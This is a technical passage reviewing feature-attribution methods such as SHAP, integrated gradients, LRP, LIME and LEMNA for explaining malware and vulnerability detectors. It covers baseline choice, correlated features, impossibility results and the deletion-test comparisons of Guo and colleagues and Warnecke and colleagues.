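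In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same thing, so a method can score them in groups, and a viewer can ignore a stray bright pixel in an otherwise dark region of the score map. Group size matters even in photographs. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one with grey squares, the resulting map centred on the main subject only if the squares were large. Neighbouring bytes in a program can also belong together, but an instruction on an Intel processor can be 1 to 15 bytes long, so a group with fixed borders will often cut one in two. Code that prepares an argument may also be far from the function that uses it. In an engineered vector or a list of permissions, the order of the entries is a convention, and adjacent entries may be unrelated.

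Finally, people can judge an explanation of an image by looking at it. Bach and colleagues designed their heat maps for a human expert to check by intuition, and this sometimes works very well. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, describes a prize-winning image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. Anyone who sees the tag highlighted in a heat map can tell that something is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues could likewise compare their scores for a retinal scan with the lesions visible in it.

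An analyst can't check a heat map over a program file at sight, because he first has to work out what the highlighted bytes are. Named features such as permissions and API calls remove that step, but he must still find out whether the program uses a call for a harmful purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical conditions because they found no empirical test that could separate a bad explanation from a badly behaved network or from the side effects of altering the input. On images, a person can at least see the worst errors of each kind.

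## What the mathematics says about baselines, missing features and correlated features

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP all compare a program with a baseline that the user has to choose. The choice of baseline can change the scores as much as the choice of method does.

### What the baseline changes

In the earlier detector that needs both calls, *f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*_1 + *x*_2 − 1), the first call encrypts data and the second deletes files. For a program that makes both calls, a baseline of (0, 0) gives each a score of 0.5. A baseline of (1, 0) could describe a backup tool that encrypts data but deletes nothing. With this baseline, integrated gradients gives the encryption call 0, because that feature has the same value in the baseline and the input. The deletion call gets the full score of 1, because the output is α at each point (1, α) on the line from the baseline to the input,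 so the slope in the second feature is 1. DeepLIFT and SHAP give the same scores.

Scores computed with the baseline (0, 0) explain how the program differs from one that does nothing, while scores computed with (1, 0) explain how it differs from a backup tool. Completeness doesn't help to choose between the two baselines, because the scores add up to 1 with both. The rule of thumb that a baseline should score near zero doesn't help either, because the detector outputs 0 at both. An analyst who sees the scores for (1, 0) without knowing the baseline would wrongly conclude that the detector ignores encryption.

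When features are recorded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, a baseline of zeros can never attribute a verdict to a missing feature, because that feature has the same value in the program and the baseline and so always gets an attribution of 0. Suppose a detector computes ReLU(*x*_1 − *x*_2), where *x*_1 marks a suspicious call and *x*_2 a valid digital signature. Its output for an unsigned program that makes the call is 1, and signing the program would reduce that to 0. A baseline of zeros still gives the call an attribution of 1 and the missing signature 0. If the baseline is instead a signed program without the call, each gets 0.5.

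Sarpong and Commey list the usual alternatives to a baseline of zeros, including the average of the data and random samples from the training set. The average is a strange baseline for programs because it would contain a fraction of every common import. A random sample is a real program, but any single one is an arbitrary choice, so SHAP users often average over a background set of many samples.

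The background set then takes over the baseline's role. For a linear model, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the interventional SHAP score as

φ_*i* = β_*i* (*x_i* − μ_*i*),

where β_*i* is the feature's weight and μ_*i* its average in the background set. Suppose the feature is the entropy of a section, scaled to run from 0 to 1, with a weight of 1 and a value of 0.6 in the program at hand. Against benign programs with an average of 0.4, it scores +0.2. Against malicious programs with an average of 0.8, it scores −0.2. The detector and the program are the same in both cases, so two studies can report opposite signs without either having made a mistake.

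Experiments on neural networks confirm that the baseline matters. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested integrated gradients on tabular data with two baselines. One set every feature to its average, which was 0 after rescaling, and the other set every feature to its minimum. The minimum was generally better for predicting how the network would respond to changes, but they stress that nobody could have known this in advance.

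### Scores for bytes that the network turns into vectors

In a raw-byte network, integrated gradients must use the embeddings, because a byte value only selects a vector and the network has no gradient with respect to it. The straight line between two embeddings passes through points that don't correspond to any byte. The problem grows with the length of the file, because all positions move along their lines at the same time. In a 100-step calculation, nearly every step gives the network a file in which every byte that differs from the baseline is represented by a blend of two embeddings.

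MalConv embeds each byte in eight dimensions, so each byte gets eight scores, which the user must also combine. Adding them preserves completeness. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares shows how strongly the byte matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the classifier's output.

Ranking bytes by the sum of their scores can give a different order from ranking them by the length of their score vectors. Suppose one byte has scores of +0.5 and −0.4 in two dimensions and 0 in the other six, while a second byte has +0.2 in one dimension and 0 elsewhere. The second byte ranks higher by sum (0.2 against 0.1), but the first ranks higher by length (about 0.64 against 0.2). Readers can't reproduce a ranking from "integrated gradients on bytes" unless the study also states which rule it used.

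### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

The two versions of SHAP differ in how they compute *v*(*S*), the output when only the features in *S* are known. Interventional SHAP draws the other features independently of *S*:

*v*_int(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)].

Conditional SHAP draws them only from programs that share the values in *S*:

*v*_cond(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S].

Here E stands for an average and *X* for a random program. Suppose *S* contains only the fact that a program has a section called UPX0. Interventional SHAP may combine this with the long import table of an unpacked video game. Conditional SHAP will almost always combine it with a short import table, because UPX produces short ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only if the features are independent.

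In a September 2026 study, researchers applied this distinction to Windows malware detectors and proved three weaknesses of conditional SHAP and one of interventional SHAP. The proofs use only the detector's outputs, so they hold for both neural networks and decision trees.

**Redundant features.** Suppose a detector uses a single feature and outputs 0.9 for one program and 0.5 on average. If there are no other features, this one gets the full difference of 0.4. Suppose the data also contains three exact copies of it that the detector doesn't use. The value of any one of the four determines the others, so the expected output in conditional SHAP becomes 0.9 once any of them is included. The first one included gets 0.4 and the rest get nothing. Each comes first in a quarter of the possible orders, so each scores 0.1. In general, *m* − 1 copies divide the used feature's score by *m*.

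**Unused features.** The detector now uses feature *B* and ignores feature *R*, which is correlated with *B* in the data. *R* might record which compiler built the program. If *R* joins second, it adds nothing, because *B* already determines the output. If *R* joins first, it moves the expected output from the overall average to the average among programs with the same compiler. *R* comes first in half of the orders, so its score is

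φ_*R* = ½ × (E[*f*(*X*) | *R* = *r*] − E[*f*(*X*)]).

If the detector's average output for programs from that compiler is 0.7, *R* gets a score of ½ × (0.7 − 0.5) = +0.1, even though the detector does not use it.

The score of *R* can also change sign with the dataset. If another dataset contains more harmless programs from the same compiler, so that the average output for that compiler's programs is 0.3 while the overall average is still 0.5, *R* scores −0.1. The compiler now appears to be evidence that the program is harmless, although neither the detector nor the program has changed.

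| What the detector sees | Conditional SHAP | Interventional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One used feature | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One used feature and three unused copies | 0.1 for each of the four | 0.4 for the used feature, 0 for the copies |
| *B* used, *R* unused, average output given *R* is 0.7 | *B* 0.3, *R* +0.1 | *B* 0.4, *R* 0 |
| *B* used, *R* unused, average output given *R* is 0.3 | *B* 0.5, *R* −0.1 | *B* 0.4, *R* 0 |

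Interventional SHAP gives unused features 0 because replacing a value that the detector ignores can't change the output.

Several of these results were known before anyone applied them to malware. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) considers the model *f*(*x*_1, *x*_2) = *x*_1 with two binary features that are always equal. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25, while interventional SHAP gives 0.5 to *x*_1 and 0 to *x*_2, which the model doesn't use. In an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), the two features agree only with probability *p*. When *x*_2 is 1, conditional SHAP gives it ½ × (*p* − ½), which is positive for *p* above one half and negative below it.

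Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a more extreme form of dilution. They estimated conditional averages directly from the training examples that share the known values. If each of a program's feature values is unique in the training data, any single known value matches only that program, so all features get equal scores whatever the detector does. A difference of 0.4 split equally across EMBER's 2,351 entries would give each about 0.00017. Real EMBER vectors also contain values that many files share, but exact byte counts can easily be unique.

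Sundararajan and Najmi applied conditional SHAP to a linear model that predicted the progress of diabetes from ten measurements. The model ignored seven of the measurements, but conditional SHAP still gave them nonzero scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten scores identical. Treating similar values as equal reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be, and they found no clear way to choose that threshold.

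### What impossible programs do to interventional SHAP

The fourth result of the 2026 study is that interventional SHAP can query the detector on programs that can't exist. Suppose that some programs have the value *a* in one group of features and others have the value *b* in a second group, but no program has both. To explain a program with *a*, interventional SHAP keeps *a* and draws the second group at random, so it will sometimes combine *a* with *b*. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also treats such off-distribution inputs as an important difference between the two versions of SHAP. Correlation between the groups doesn't prove that the combination is impossible, since it may just be rare, but training does little to shape the detector's output on rare combinations either.

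A small example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose half of all programs are packed and have a short import table, and the other half are unpacked and have a long one. Two detectors both output a logit of 1 for the packed programs and 0 for the unpacked ones, so they agree on every program that exists. They differ only on an impossible combination, a packed program with a long import table. The first detector outputs 0 for it and the second outputs −3. Both output 0 for the other impossible combination, an unpacked program with a short import table.

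For a packed program, interventional SHAP gives each of the two features 0.25 in the first detector. In the second, it gives packing −0.5 and the short import table +1. An analyst would conclude that packing lowered the program's score, although every packed program in the data scores higher than every unpacked one. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25 in both detectors, because it uses only combinations of features that occur in real programs.

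This weakness matters more for neural networks than the three weaknesses of conditional SHAP, because KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP normally fill in missing features from a baseline or a background set without regard to the features they keep. Explanations of a malware network will therefore rarely credit features the network doesn't use, but they depend heavily on the network's outputs for programs that don't exist.

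### The experiments on malware detectors

The 2026 study tested its results on three datasets of Windows programs: EMBER-2018, EMBER2024 and BODMAS. Its detectors were boosted decision trees, trained with the LightGBM and XGBoost libraries. Their AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious file above a random benign one, was between 0.953 and 0.996. The study used accurate detectors so that nobody could blame odd explanations on a poor model. None of them was a neural network, so the size of the effects may differ for networks, although the proofs still apply.

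One experiment measured how strongly the feature groups depend on one another in EMBER-2018 and BODMAS. The byte histogram, the string statistics and the joint histogram of bytes and entropy were correlated with one another, and more weakly with the section and header features. The pattern was clearer in BODMAS. These correlations are good evidence that the groups aren't independent, as one would also expect from the effects of packing.

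For EMBER2024, the researchers instead measured interaction information, which is the information two groups provide about the prediction together beyond what each provides alone. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, involved the header, the imports, the digital signature and the data directories (the pointers to tables later in the file). They infer that interventional SHAP is unreliable on EMBER2024 because it separates groups that are informative only in combination.

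This inference is weak. Suppose a detector fires when exactly one of two features is present, and the features occur independently, each in half of all programs. Neither feature alone predicts the output, but together they determine it, so the interaction information is as high as it can be. Yet all four combinations occur in real programs, so interventional SHAP never evaluates the detector on an impossible one. In the packing example, by contrast, the two features duplicate each other completely, and interventional SHAP fails. High interaction information therefore doesn't show that interventional SHAP will evaluate the detector on impossible programs, whereas redundancy can cause it to do so.

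The other experiment tested the 1/*m* rule on EMBER-2018. The researchers added an exact copy of each of 20 features and compared the total SHAP credit of the originals before and after. With LightGBM, the originals' total fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%. The rule predicts a 50% loss for one copy, so the result appears to match it closely. The copies received 2.262, and the detector's accuracy did not change.

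The design doesn't support such a strong conclusion, though, because the detector probably didn't stay the same. The researchers describe it as fixed, but they explain the LightGBM results by saying that additional copies enter few or no splits, which are the points where a tree branches on a feature. A trained tree can't acquire new splits, so copies can enter them only if the researchers retrained the trees with the copies included.

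The SHAP variant matters here too. The name "TreeSHAP" doesn't identify the variant, because the SHAP software's documentation lists interventional, path-dependent and automatic options. According to SHAP's community documentation, the path-dependent option fills in missing features using the number of training samples that went down each branch of a tree. Neither the interventional nor the path-dependent option gives credit to a feature that appears in no split, so if the trees had really stayed fixed, TreeSHAP would have given all the copies zero credit.

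The researchers most likely retrained the trees and then applied TreeSHAP. In that case, the model used the copies, and the loss of 0.495 mostly reflects how LightGBM distributed its splits between identical columns. Exact conditional SHAP could credit the copies without any retraining, but it must give a feature and its exact copy equal scores in every file, because they carry the same information. In the experiment, the copies received almost 10% more than the originals.

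With 100 copies of a feature, the 1/*m* rule predicts a 99% loss of credit. When the researchers added up to 100 copies per feature group, the loss with LightGBM settled at 40–50%. With XGBoost it averaged 37.9%, and the median was only 28.9%. Some groups lost more than 80% of their credit, and others briefly gained some. The researchers attribute these differences to the way each library chooses among identical features. That is plausible, but it makes the experiment a test of the training procedure rather than of the 1/*m* rule, which is a theorem.

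Retraining a detector may change which of a group of redundant features it relies on, even if its accuracy stays the same. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that if one detector relies more on feature *j* and another more on feature *k*, any single ranking used for both must either order the two features wrongly for one detector or give them equal rank.

Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models, which reduced reversals to below 1% in their tests. The average may help someone who wants to know which features are useful in general. It is less suitable for explaining a false alarm, because it describes all the retrained models and the developer needs an explanation of the one detector that flagged his program.

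### True to the model or true to the data

The case for using interventional SHAP to explain a detector rests on a distinction that Janzing and colleagues draw between the real properties of an object and the numbers fed into an algorithm. Packing a program may shorten its import table, but that causal link exists outside the detector. The detector takes each number as a separate input, so one can ask what would happen if somebody set that number to a different value.

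Causal theory distinguishes this question from what one would expect after observing the value. Setting an input doesn't change the other inputs, so Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should sample those inputs independently of the value it has set. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to treat the interventional calculation as an approximation of the conditional one, and attempts to improve the approximation make the explanation worse.

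This argument answers the complaint about unused features, but it doesn't make the detector's output on impossible programs more informative. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) therefore identifies serious issues with both interventional SHAP, which queries off-distribution inputs, and conditional SHAP, which requires an additional model of how the features are related. Building that model is hard. Even for a linear detector with normally distributed features, Chen and colleagues' direct calculation for *n* features takes on the order of *n*³ × 2^*n* steps, too many to be practical with thousands of features. Approximations exist, but any error in them becomes an error in the explanation.

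Chen and colleagues argue that both versions are legitimate and that the choice depends on the purpose, because interventional SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data". To illustrate what interventional SHAP is good for, they trained a linear model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by interventional SHAP. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score β_*i* (*x_i* − μ_*i*) is exactly how much the model's output falls when the feature is set to its average. The experiment illustrates what the scores mean but gives little reason to expect the same success with a neural network.

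Their example of the second purpose comes from cancer research. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than interventional SHAP did, because the linear model had picked a few genes from each correlated group and ignored the rest. Training the model with a penalty that spreads weight over correlated features made interventional SHAP spread the credit as well. Dilution can therefore come from the detector itself. In the example above, if a network gives equal weight to four identical features, interventional SHAP also correctly gives each of them 0.1.

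A developer trying to remove a false alarm needs an explanation that is true to the model, since changing a feature that the detector ignores won't help. A researcher who studies which traits accompany malicious behaviour may prefer one that is true to the data. Even then, the scores reflect the programs in the dataset, which may differ from those in circulation.

Conditional SHAP's tendency to credit unused features can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP credited body mass index, which was not an input to the model but is correlated with the features it did use. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect models that depend indirectly on a sensitive characteristic. Similarly, an analyst could add a feature for "this file is packed" to the explanation of a malware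 detector that has no such input. A high score would suggest that the detector responds to traces of packing, although other traits that packed files share could produce the same score.

Redundancy causes less trouble if SHAP treats related features as a single player. In the earlier example, a group of four identical features gets the full 0.4, whichever of them the detector uses. EMBER's eight feature groups have only 2^8 = 256 subsets, so the exact Shapley formula becomes feasible. The explanation is coarse, however, because it gives one score to the whole import table and none to individual functions. Interventional SHAP would still combine the header of one program with the sections of another.

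### A limit that applies to integrated gradients and SHAP alike

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that integrated gradients, SHAP and all other methods with the common properties of completeness and linearity can fail to predict how a model responds when a feature changes. Even a perfect baseline or background would not remove this more general problem. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

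A feature's score correctly describes the difference from the baseline but doesn't show which way to change the file. Suppose a detector's only feature is *x*, the proportion of a file that looks encrypted, with a baseline of 0, and a program has *x* = 0.8. One detector outputs 0.5 up to *x* = 0.4 and then rises with a slope of 1, reaching 0.9 at *x* = 0.8. Another rises from 0.5 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 0.7 and then falls with a slope of −1, so it also outputs 0.9 at *x* = 0.8. By completeness, *x* gets a score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 in both cases, but reducing *x* slightly lowers the first detector's output and raises the second's.

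Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours one might want to tell apart. This limits any test that uses only the attribution scores. The test's sensitivity is the chance that it detects the behaviour when present, and its specificity is the chance that it correctly reports the behaviour's absence. In the worst case over all models, the two add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

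The theorem requires a feature that can vary continuously around its current value, a baseline that puts some weight outside that neighbourhood, and a class of models flexible enough to change slope within it. ReLU networks easily meet the last condition. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also extends to discrete features with more than a few values, which would include byte counts. It doesn't directly cover features that are only present or absent, but the both-calls and either-call detectors show a similar failure for these. They get the same attribution scores but respond differently when a call is removed.

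The theorem shows that completeness and linearity don't guarantee that a method gives any information about how the model will respond to a change. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to write that the theorem proves the two can't coexist. Sarpong and Commey also misstate it, describing it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

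A worst-case theorem does not show whether trained networks behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attribution scores could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

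These experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but they don't show how the methods perform on malware. The tables had roughly ten features each, far fewer than EMBER, and the tests changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. An analyst is more likely to ask what happens if a developer removes a call or stops packing the program, which is a much larger change. Integrated gradients and SHAP might do better on such questions when the baseline resembles the altered program, because completeness then ties their total score to the effect of the whole change.

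Gradients do well in the theory because they describe only how the model behaves very close to the input. ε-LRP shares this advantage on ReLU networks, where it nearly equals gradient-times-input, so dividing a feature's score by its value approximately recovers the gradient unless that value is 0. But the advantage applies to tiny changes, and a developer can't make a tiny change to a byte or partly remove a call.

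Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing directly how a model responds to changes, by altering the features and running it again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in a group of ten features can move the output by more than 1%, assuming that the output never changes faster than the features do. The check detects a sensitive model over 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so an analyst must first narrow the question to a few of them. For malware, the analyst must also make sure that each altered vector describes a program that somebody could build, or the test will again measure the detector's response to impossible programs.

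## Controlled comparisons that delete the top-ranked features

There is no known correct explanation of a malware verdict to check an attribution method's scores against, so researchers mostly rely on a deletion test. They remove the features with the highest scores, run the classifier again and measure how far its output falls. A steep fall suggests that the classifier depends on those features. Between 2018 and 2020, three groups ran such tests on malware detectors, and each recommended different methods.

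### LIME and LEMNA

Two of the methods in these comparisons are black-box methods that approximate the classifier with a simpler model. The older one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. To explain the verdict on a program *x*, LIME makes a few hundred altered copies *x*_1, *x*_2, … by setting random features to 0, and runs the classifier *f* on each copy. It then looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

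Σ_*i* π(*x_i*) (*f*(*x_i*) − *g*(*x_i*))² + Ω(*g*).

The weight π(*x_i*) is larger for copies that resemble *x*, and Ω penalises models that use many features. The coefficients of *g* are the attribution scores. KernelSHAP solves the same kind of problem without the penalty and with different weights. Sarpong and Commey point out that LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, so its scores lack the guarantees of Shapley's formula.

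Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, argued that LIME makes two assumptions that security data often violate: that the classifier is almost linear near *x*, and that features act independently. Most white-box methods of the time had a different problem because they were designed for convolutional image networks. Guo and colleagues also thought that security needs more precise explanations than image recognition does. A viewer can still understand an explanation of a photograph that is slightly wrong at the edges of an object, but one wrongly highlighted byte can make an analyst misread the code.

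Their own method, LEMNA (Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation), replaces the single linear model with a mixture of *K* linear models:

*y* = Σ_*k* π_*k* (β_*k* · *x* + ε_*k*).

Here β_*k* holds the coefficients of model *k*, π_*k* is its share in the mixture and ε_*k* is random noise. LEMNA alternates between assigning the altered copies to the models and refitting each model to its copies. The coefficients of the model that best fits the classifier around *x* are the explanation.

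If the shares π_*k* are constants, the mixture's weighted sum is linear in *x*, with coefficients Σ_*k* π_*k* β_*k*, so the sum alone has no advantage over LIME's linear model. Any advantage must come from the assignment step, which can separate the copies near *x* from those on which the classifier behaves differently.

LEMNA handles dependent features with a constraint called fused lasso:

Σ_*j* |β_*k,j* − β_*k,j*−1| ≤ *S*.

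The constraint limits the total difference between the coefficients of neighbouring features to *S*, so that the bytes of one instruction, for example, get similar scores. But this also means that no two coefficients in the whole sequence can differ by more than *S*. Guo and colleagues set *S* to 0.0001 for sequences of 200 bytes. Taken literally, this makes all 200 scores nearly equal, so the ranking depends on tiny differences. For PDF features, which have no meaningful order, they set *S* to 10,000, which effectively switches the constraint off.

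The LEMNA paper tested the method on two classifiers. The first was a recurrent network that finds where functions start in machine code, trained on 2,200 programs, and the second was a fully connected network that detects malicious PDF files from 135 yes-or-no features, trained and tested on about 10,000 files. LEMNA approximated the classifiers' output with a typical error of 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.12 to 0.18 for LIME. However, LEMNA fits six linear models where LIME fits one, and six will almost always fit better, so the lower error is weak evidence that the model LEMNA picks for the explanation is right.

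Their other tests are more informative. The first was a deletion test. In the second, they copied the values of the top-ranked features into a random example of the opposite class and checked whether that example's label changed. In the third, they kept only the top-ranked features and gave all the others random values.

Deleting the top-ranked features tests whether they are necessary for a verdict, while keeping only those features tests whether they are sufficient. A feature can be one without being the other, as the earlier toy detectors show. In the detector that needs both calls, each call is necessary but not sufficient. In the detector that needs only one of them, each call is sufficient, so neither is necessary when the program makes both. A study that only deletes features will therefore undervalue a correct explanation of the second detector.

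LEMNA did well on all three tests. Removing the top five of 200 bytes left the function finder's label unchanged in at most 25% of cases. Copying the top five features of one PDF file into another changed the second file's label 75% of the time. LIME did no better than random selection on the PDF files. But the paper compares LEMNA only with LIME and random selection, apart from a footnote stating that SHAP was slow and did worse than LIME. The tests included no white-box method.

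Guo and colleagues also used LEMNA to investigate errors. In one false alarm, the function finder had marked a byte in the middle of a function as the start of a function, and LEMNA gave the highest score to the byte before it, C3, a return instruction. Functions usually end with a return, but here the compiler had placed one in the middle. For every such error, the researchers made a few training examples with the five misleading features replaced by random values, then retrained the network.

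On 3,000 PDF files, retraining reduced missed malware from 28 files to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. These numbers don't separate the effect of LEMNA's choice of features from the effect of retraining on more examples.

### Six methods on four systems

Warnecke and colleagues compared LEMNA with LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, ε-LRP and plain gradients. Besides Drebin+ and VulDeePecker, they tested the methods on Mimicus+, a reimplementation of Guo and colleagues' PDF detector, and on DAMD, a convolutional network that reads the opcodes of an entire Android app. A DAMD input can contain more than half a million opcodes, but the dataset has only 2,123 apps. The four systems' accuracy ranged from 90.8% to 99.4%.

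The researchers first checked whether the methods agree by comparing each method's top ten features (top 50 for DAMD). The lists differed considerably, and on VulDeePecker every method produced a different list.

In one VulDeePecker example, a program overflows a buffer by copying 100 characters into a space for 50. Integrated gradients highlighted the function wmemset, which fills the string to be copied. LIME highlighted memmove, which does the copying, and counted wmemset as evidence against a vulnerability. The overflow happens in memmove, so a programmer would prefer LIME's answer, but that doesn't show which function the network relied on.

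Warnecke and colleagues therefore measured what they call descriptive accuracy:

DA_*k*(*x*) = *f*(*x* | *x*_1 = 0, …, *x_k* = 0)_*c*.

Here *x*_1 to *x_k* are the *k* features with the highest scores, and *c* is the class the network originally chose. They plotted the network's score for this class as *k* grows and calculated the area under the curve. An area near 1 means deleting the top-ranked features hardly changes the output, so a smaller area is better. For Drebin+ and Mimicus+, they set deleted features to 0; for DAMD, they replaced the opcodes with one that does nothing; and for VulDeePecker, they used an embedding of zeros.

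| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 |
| ε-LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Plain gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 |

Integrated gradients did best on the three malware detectors, with ε-LRP close behind. On DAMD, only these two methods found opcodes whose deletion had much effect. LIME did slightly better than the other methods on VulDeePecker.

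Plain gradients nearly equalled ε-LRP on Drebin+ and Mimicus+, probably because the features there are either 0 or 1. On ReLU networks, ε-LRP is close to gradient-times-input, so it gives features with the value 1 nearly the same scores as plain gradients do. The two methods score features with the value 0 differently, but deleting those features has no effect. Multiplying by the input does matter on DAMD and VulDeePecker, which use embeddings.

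The Mimicus+ results contradict those of Guo and colleagues, who found LEMNA far better than LIME on the same kind of detector with the same 135 features. Here LIME did better, with an area of 0.257 compared with 0.405 for LEMNA. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA and used three linear models in the mixture instead of six, which may account for some of the difference. However, Guo and colleagues found that changing the number of models from six to four barely affected their results on the function finder.

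### Sparsity, stability and run time

An explanation can identify the right features and still be useless if it also highlights thousands of others. To measure sparsity, Warnecke and colleagues scaled each explanation's scores to lie between −1 and 1, made a normalised histogram *h* of them, and computed the "mass around zero",

MAZ(*r*) = ∫ *h*(*s*) d*s*, taken from −*r* to *r*.

This is the share of features whose scores lie within *r* of zero. If nearly all features score close to 0, the area under the MAZ curve is close to 1. They also repeated each explanation three times to see whether the top-ranked features stayed the same, and measured the run time on an ordinary processor. The differences were largest on DAMD:

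| Method on DAMD | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Overlap of top 50 between runs | Seconds per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.69 |
| ε-LRP | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.013 |
| Plain gradients | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.011 |
| LIME | 0.833 | 0.040 | 0.74 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.713 | 0.007 | 4.5 |
| LEMNA | 0.625 | 0.016 | 690 |

For one malicious app, ε-LRP gave 14 opcodes a scaled score above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048 a score that high. LEMNA's fused lasso is probably the reason. At the DAMD setting of *S* = 0.001, no two of LEMNA's coefficients can differ by more than 0.001, so if one opcode scores high, the others do too.

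An overlap of 0.007 means that two runs of KernelSHAP on the same app shared an average of about a third of an opcode out of 50, so the two lists usually had nothing in common. The instability of LIME and LEMNA on DAMD isn't surprising, because they had only 500 altered copies from which to estimate up to half a million coefficients. But even on Mimicus+, where there were more copies than features, the overlap was only 0.446 for LIME, 0.304 for LEMNA and 0.411 for KernelSHAP.

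LEMNA's 690 seconds are more than 11 minutes for one app, and the largest app took about an hour. The times for the black-box methods exclude creating the altered copies and running the network on them.

### Empty explanations

Black-box methods can also fail to produce any explanation. Warnecke and colleagues give the example of a benign Android app for which KernelSHAP returned a score of 0 for every feature. The regression needs some altered copies that the network assigns to the opposite class, and they found that 5% can be enough. In Drebin+, 97.1% of malicious apps reach this level but only 31% of benign ones do. (Their appendix gives 32.6% in the text and 24.2% in a table, which doesn't change the picture.)

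The imbalance arises because only a few features make an app look malicious. Setting random features to 0 often removes those few but almost never makes a benign app look malicious. When a detector misses a malicious app, it has labelled the app "benign", so the explanation is likely to be empty in the case where an analyst most needs one. A false alarm is easier to explain because the detector has labelled the app "malicious".

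Some of these failures may be avoidable. The 5% requirement makes sense if the regression is fitted only to class labels, which are almost all the same when the requirement isn't met. The logit would still vary among copies classified as benign, so a regression on the logit might give an explanation where one on the labels gives zeros.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP for security systems, and LIME where the network's weights are unavailable. Another option without the weights is to train a substitute network on the original's predictions and apply a white-box method to the substitute. When they tried this with LRP, the substitutes' ten top-ranked features overlapped with the original's by about 0.7 on Drebin+ and about 0.55 on Mimicus+.

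These overlaps are hard to interpret without knowing how many features each file has. LRP gives absent features a score of 0, so its top ten normally come from those present. If an app has 20 features, two random selections of ten share five on average, an overlap of 0.5.

### What the explanations showed about the detectors

Warnecke and colleagues also read the explanations as an analyst would. In their best example, from DAMD, LRP and integrated gradients highlighted the same opcode sequence in every app from the Android malware family GoldDream. The sequence starts by calling a method, storing the result and testing whether it is zero. It belongs to a function that intercepts text messages and phone calls and saves them to files, which the malware later sends to a server. For two other families, DroidKungFu and DroidDream, the highlighted opcodes belonged to code that exploits vulnerabilities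 or installs the malware permanently.

This shows that the two methods can lead an analyst to malicious code in an input with hundreds of thousands of opcodes. It is weaker evidence that the network recognises malicious behaviour. Apps from the same family often share code, and the researchers split the apps into training and test data without separating the families. A network that had memorised a piece of GoldDream's code would produce the same explanation.

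The explanations for malicious apps in Drebin+ were also plausible. High scores went to the permission to send text messages, the permission to read the phone's state and an API call that reads the SIM card's country. These features fit malware such as FakeInstaller, which secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers.

The explanations for benign apps were harder to interpret. For several of these apps, the highest-scoring features were having a touchscreen, appearing in the app launcher and requesting internet access. Malicious apps often have these features too, so Warnecke and colleagues conclude that the combination is an artefact of the dataset.

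The methods may have contributed to this result. Even if an app looks benign because it doesn't request permission to send text messages, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros both give the missing permission a score of zero. They distribute their scores among the features the app does have, which are often ones most apps share.

In Mimicus+, the strongest signs of malware were two counts of JavaScript elements. One of them was above zero in 88% of malicious files and 6% of benign ones. JavaScript is a reasonable thing to look for in a malicious PDF, but the researchers found it unsatisfying that the detector relied on so few indicators. The detector also used features with no apparent connection to security, such as the number of US-letter-sized boxes.

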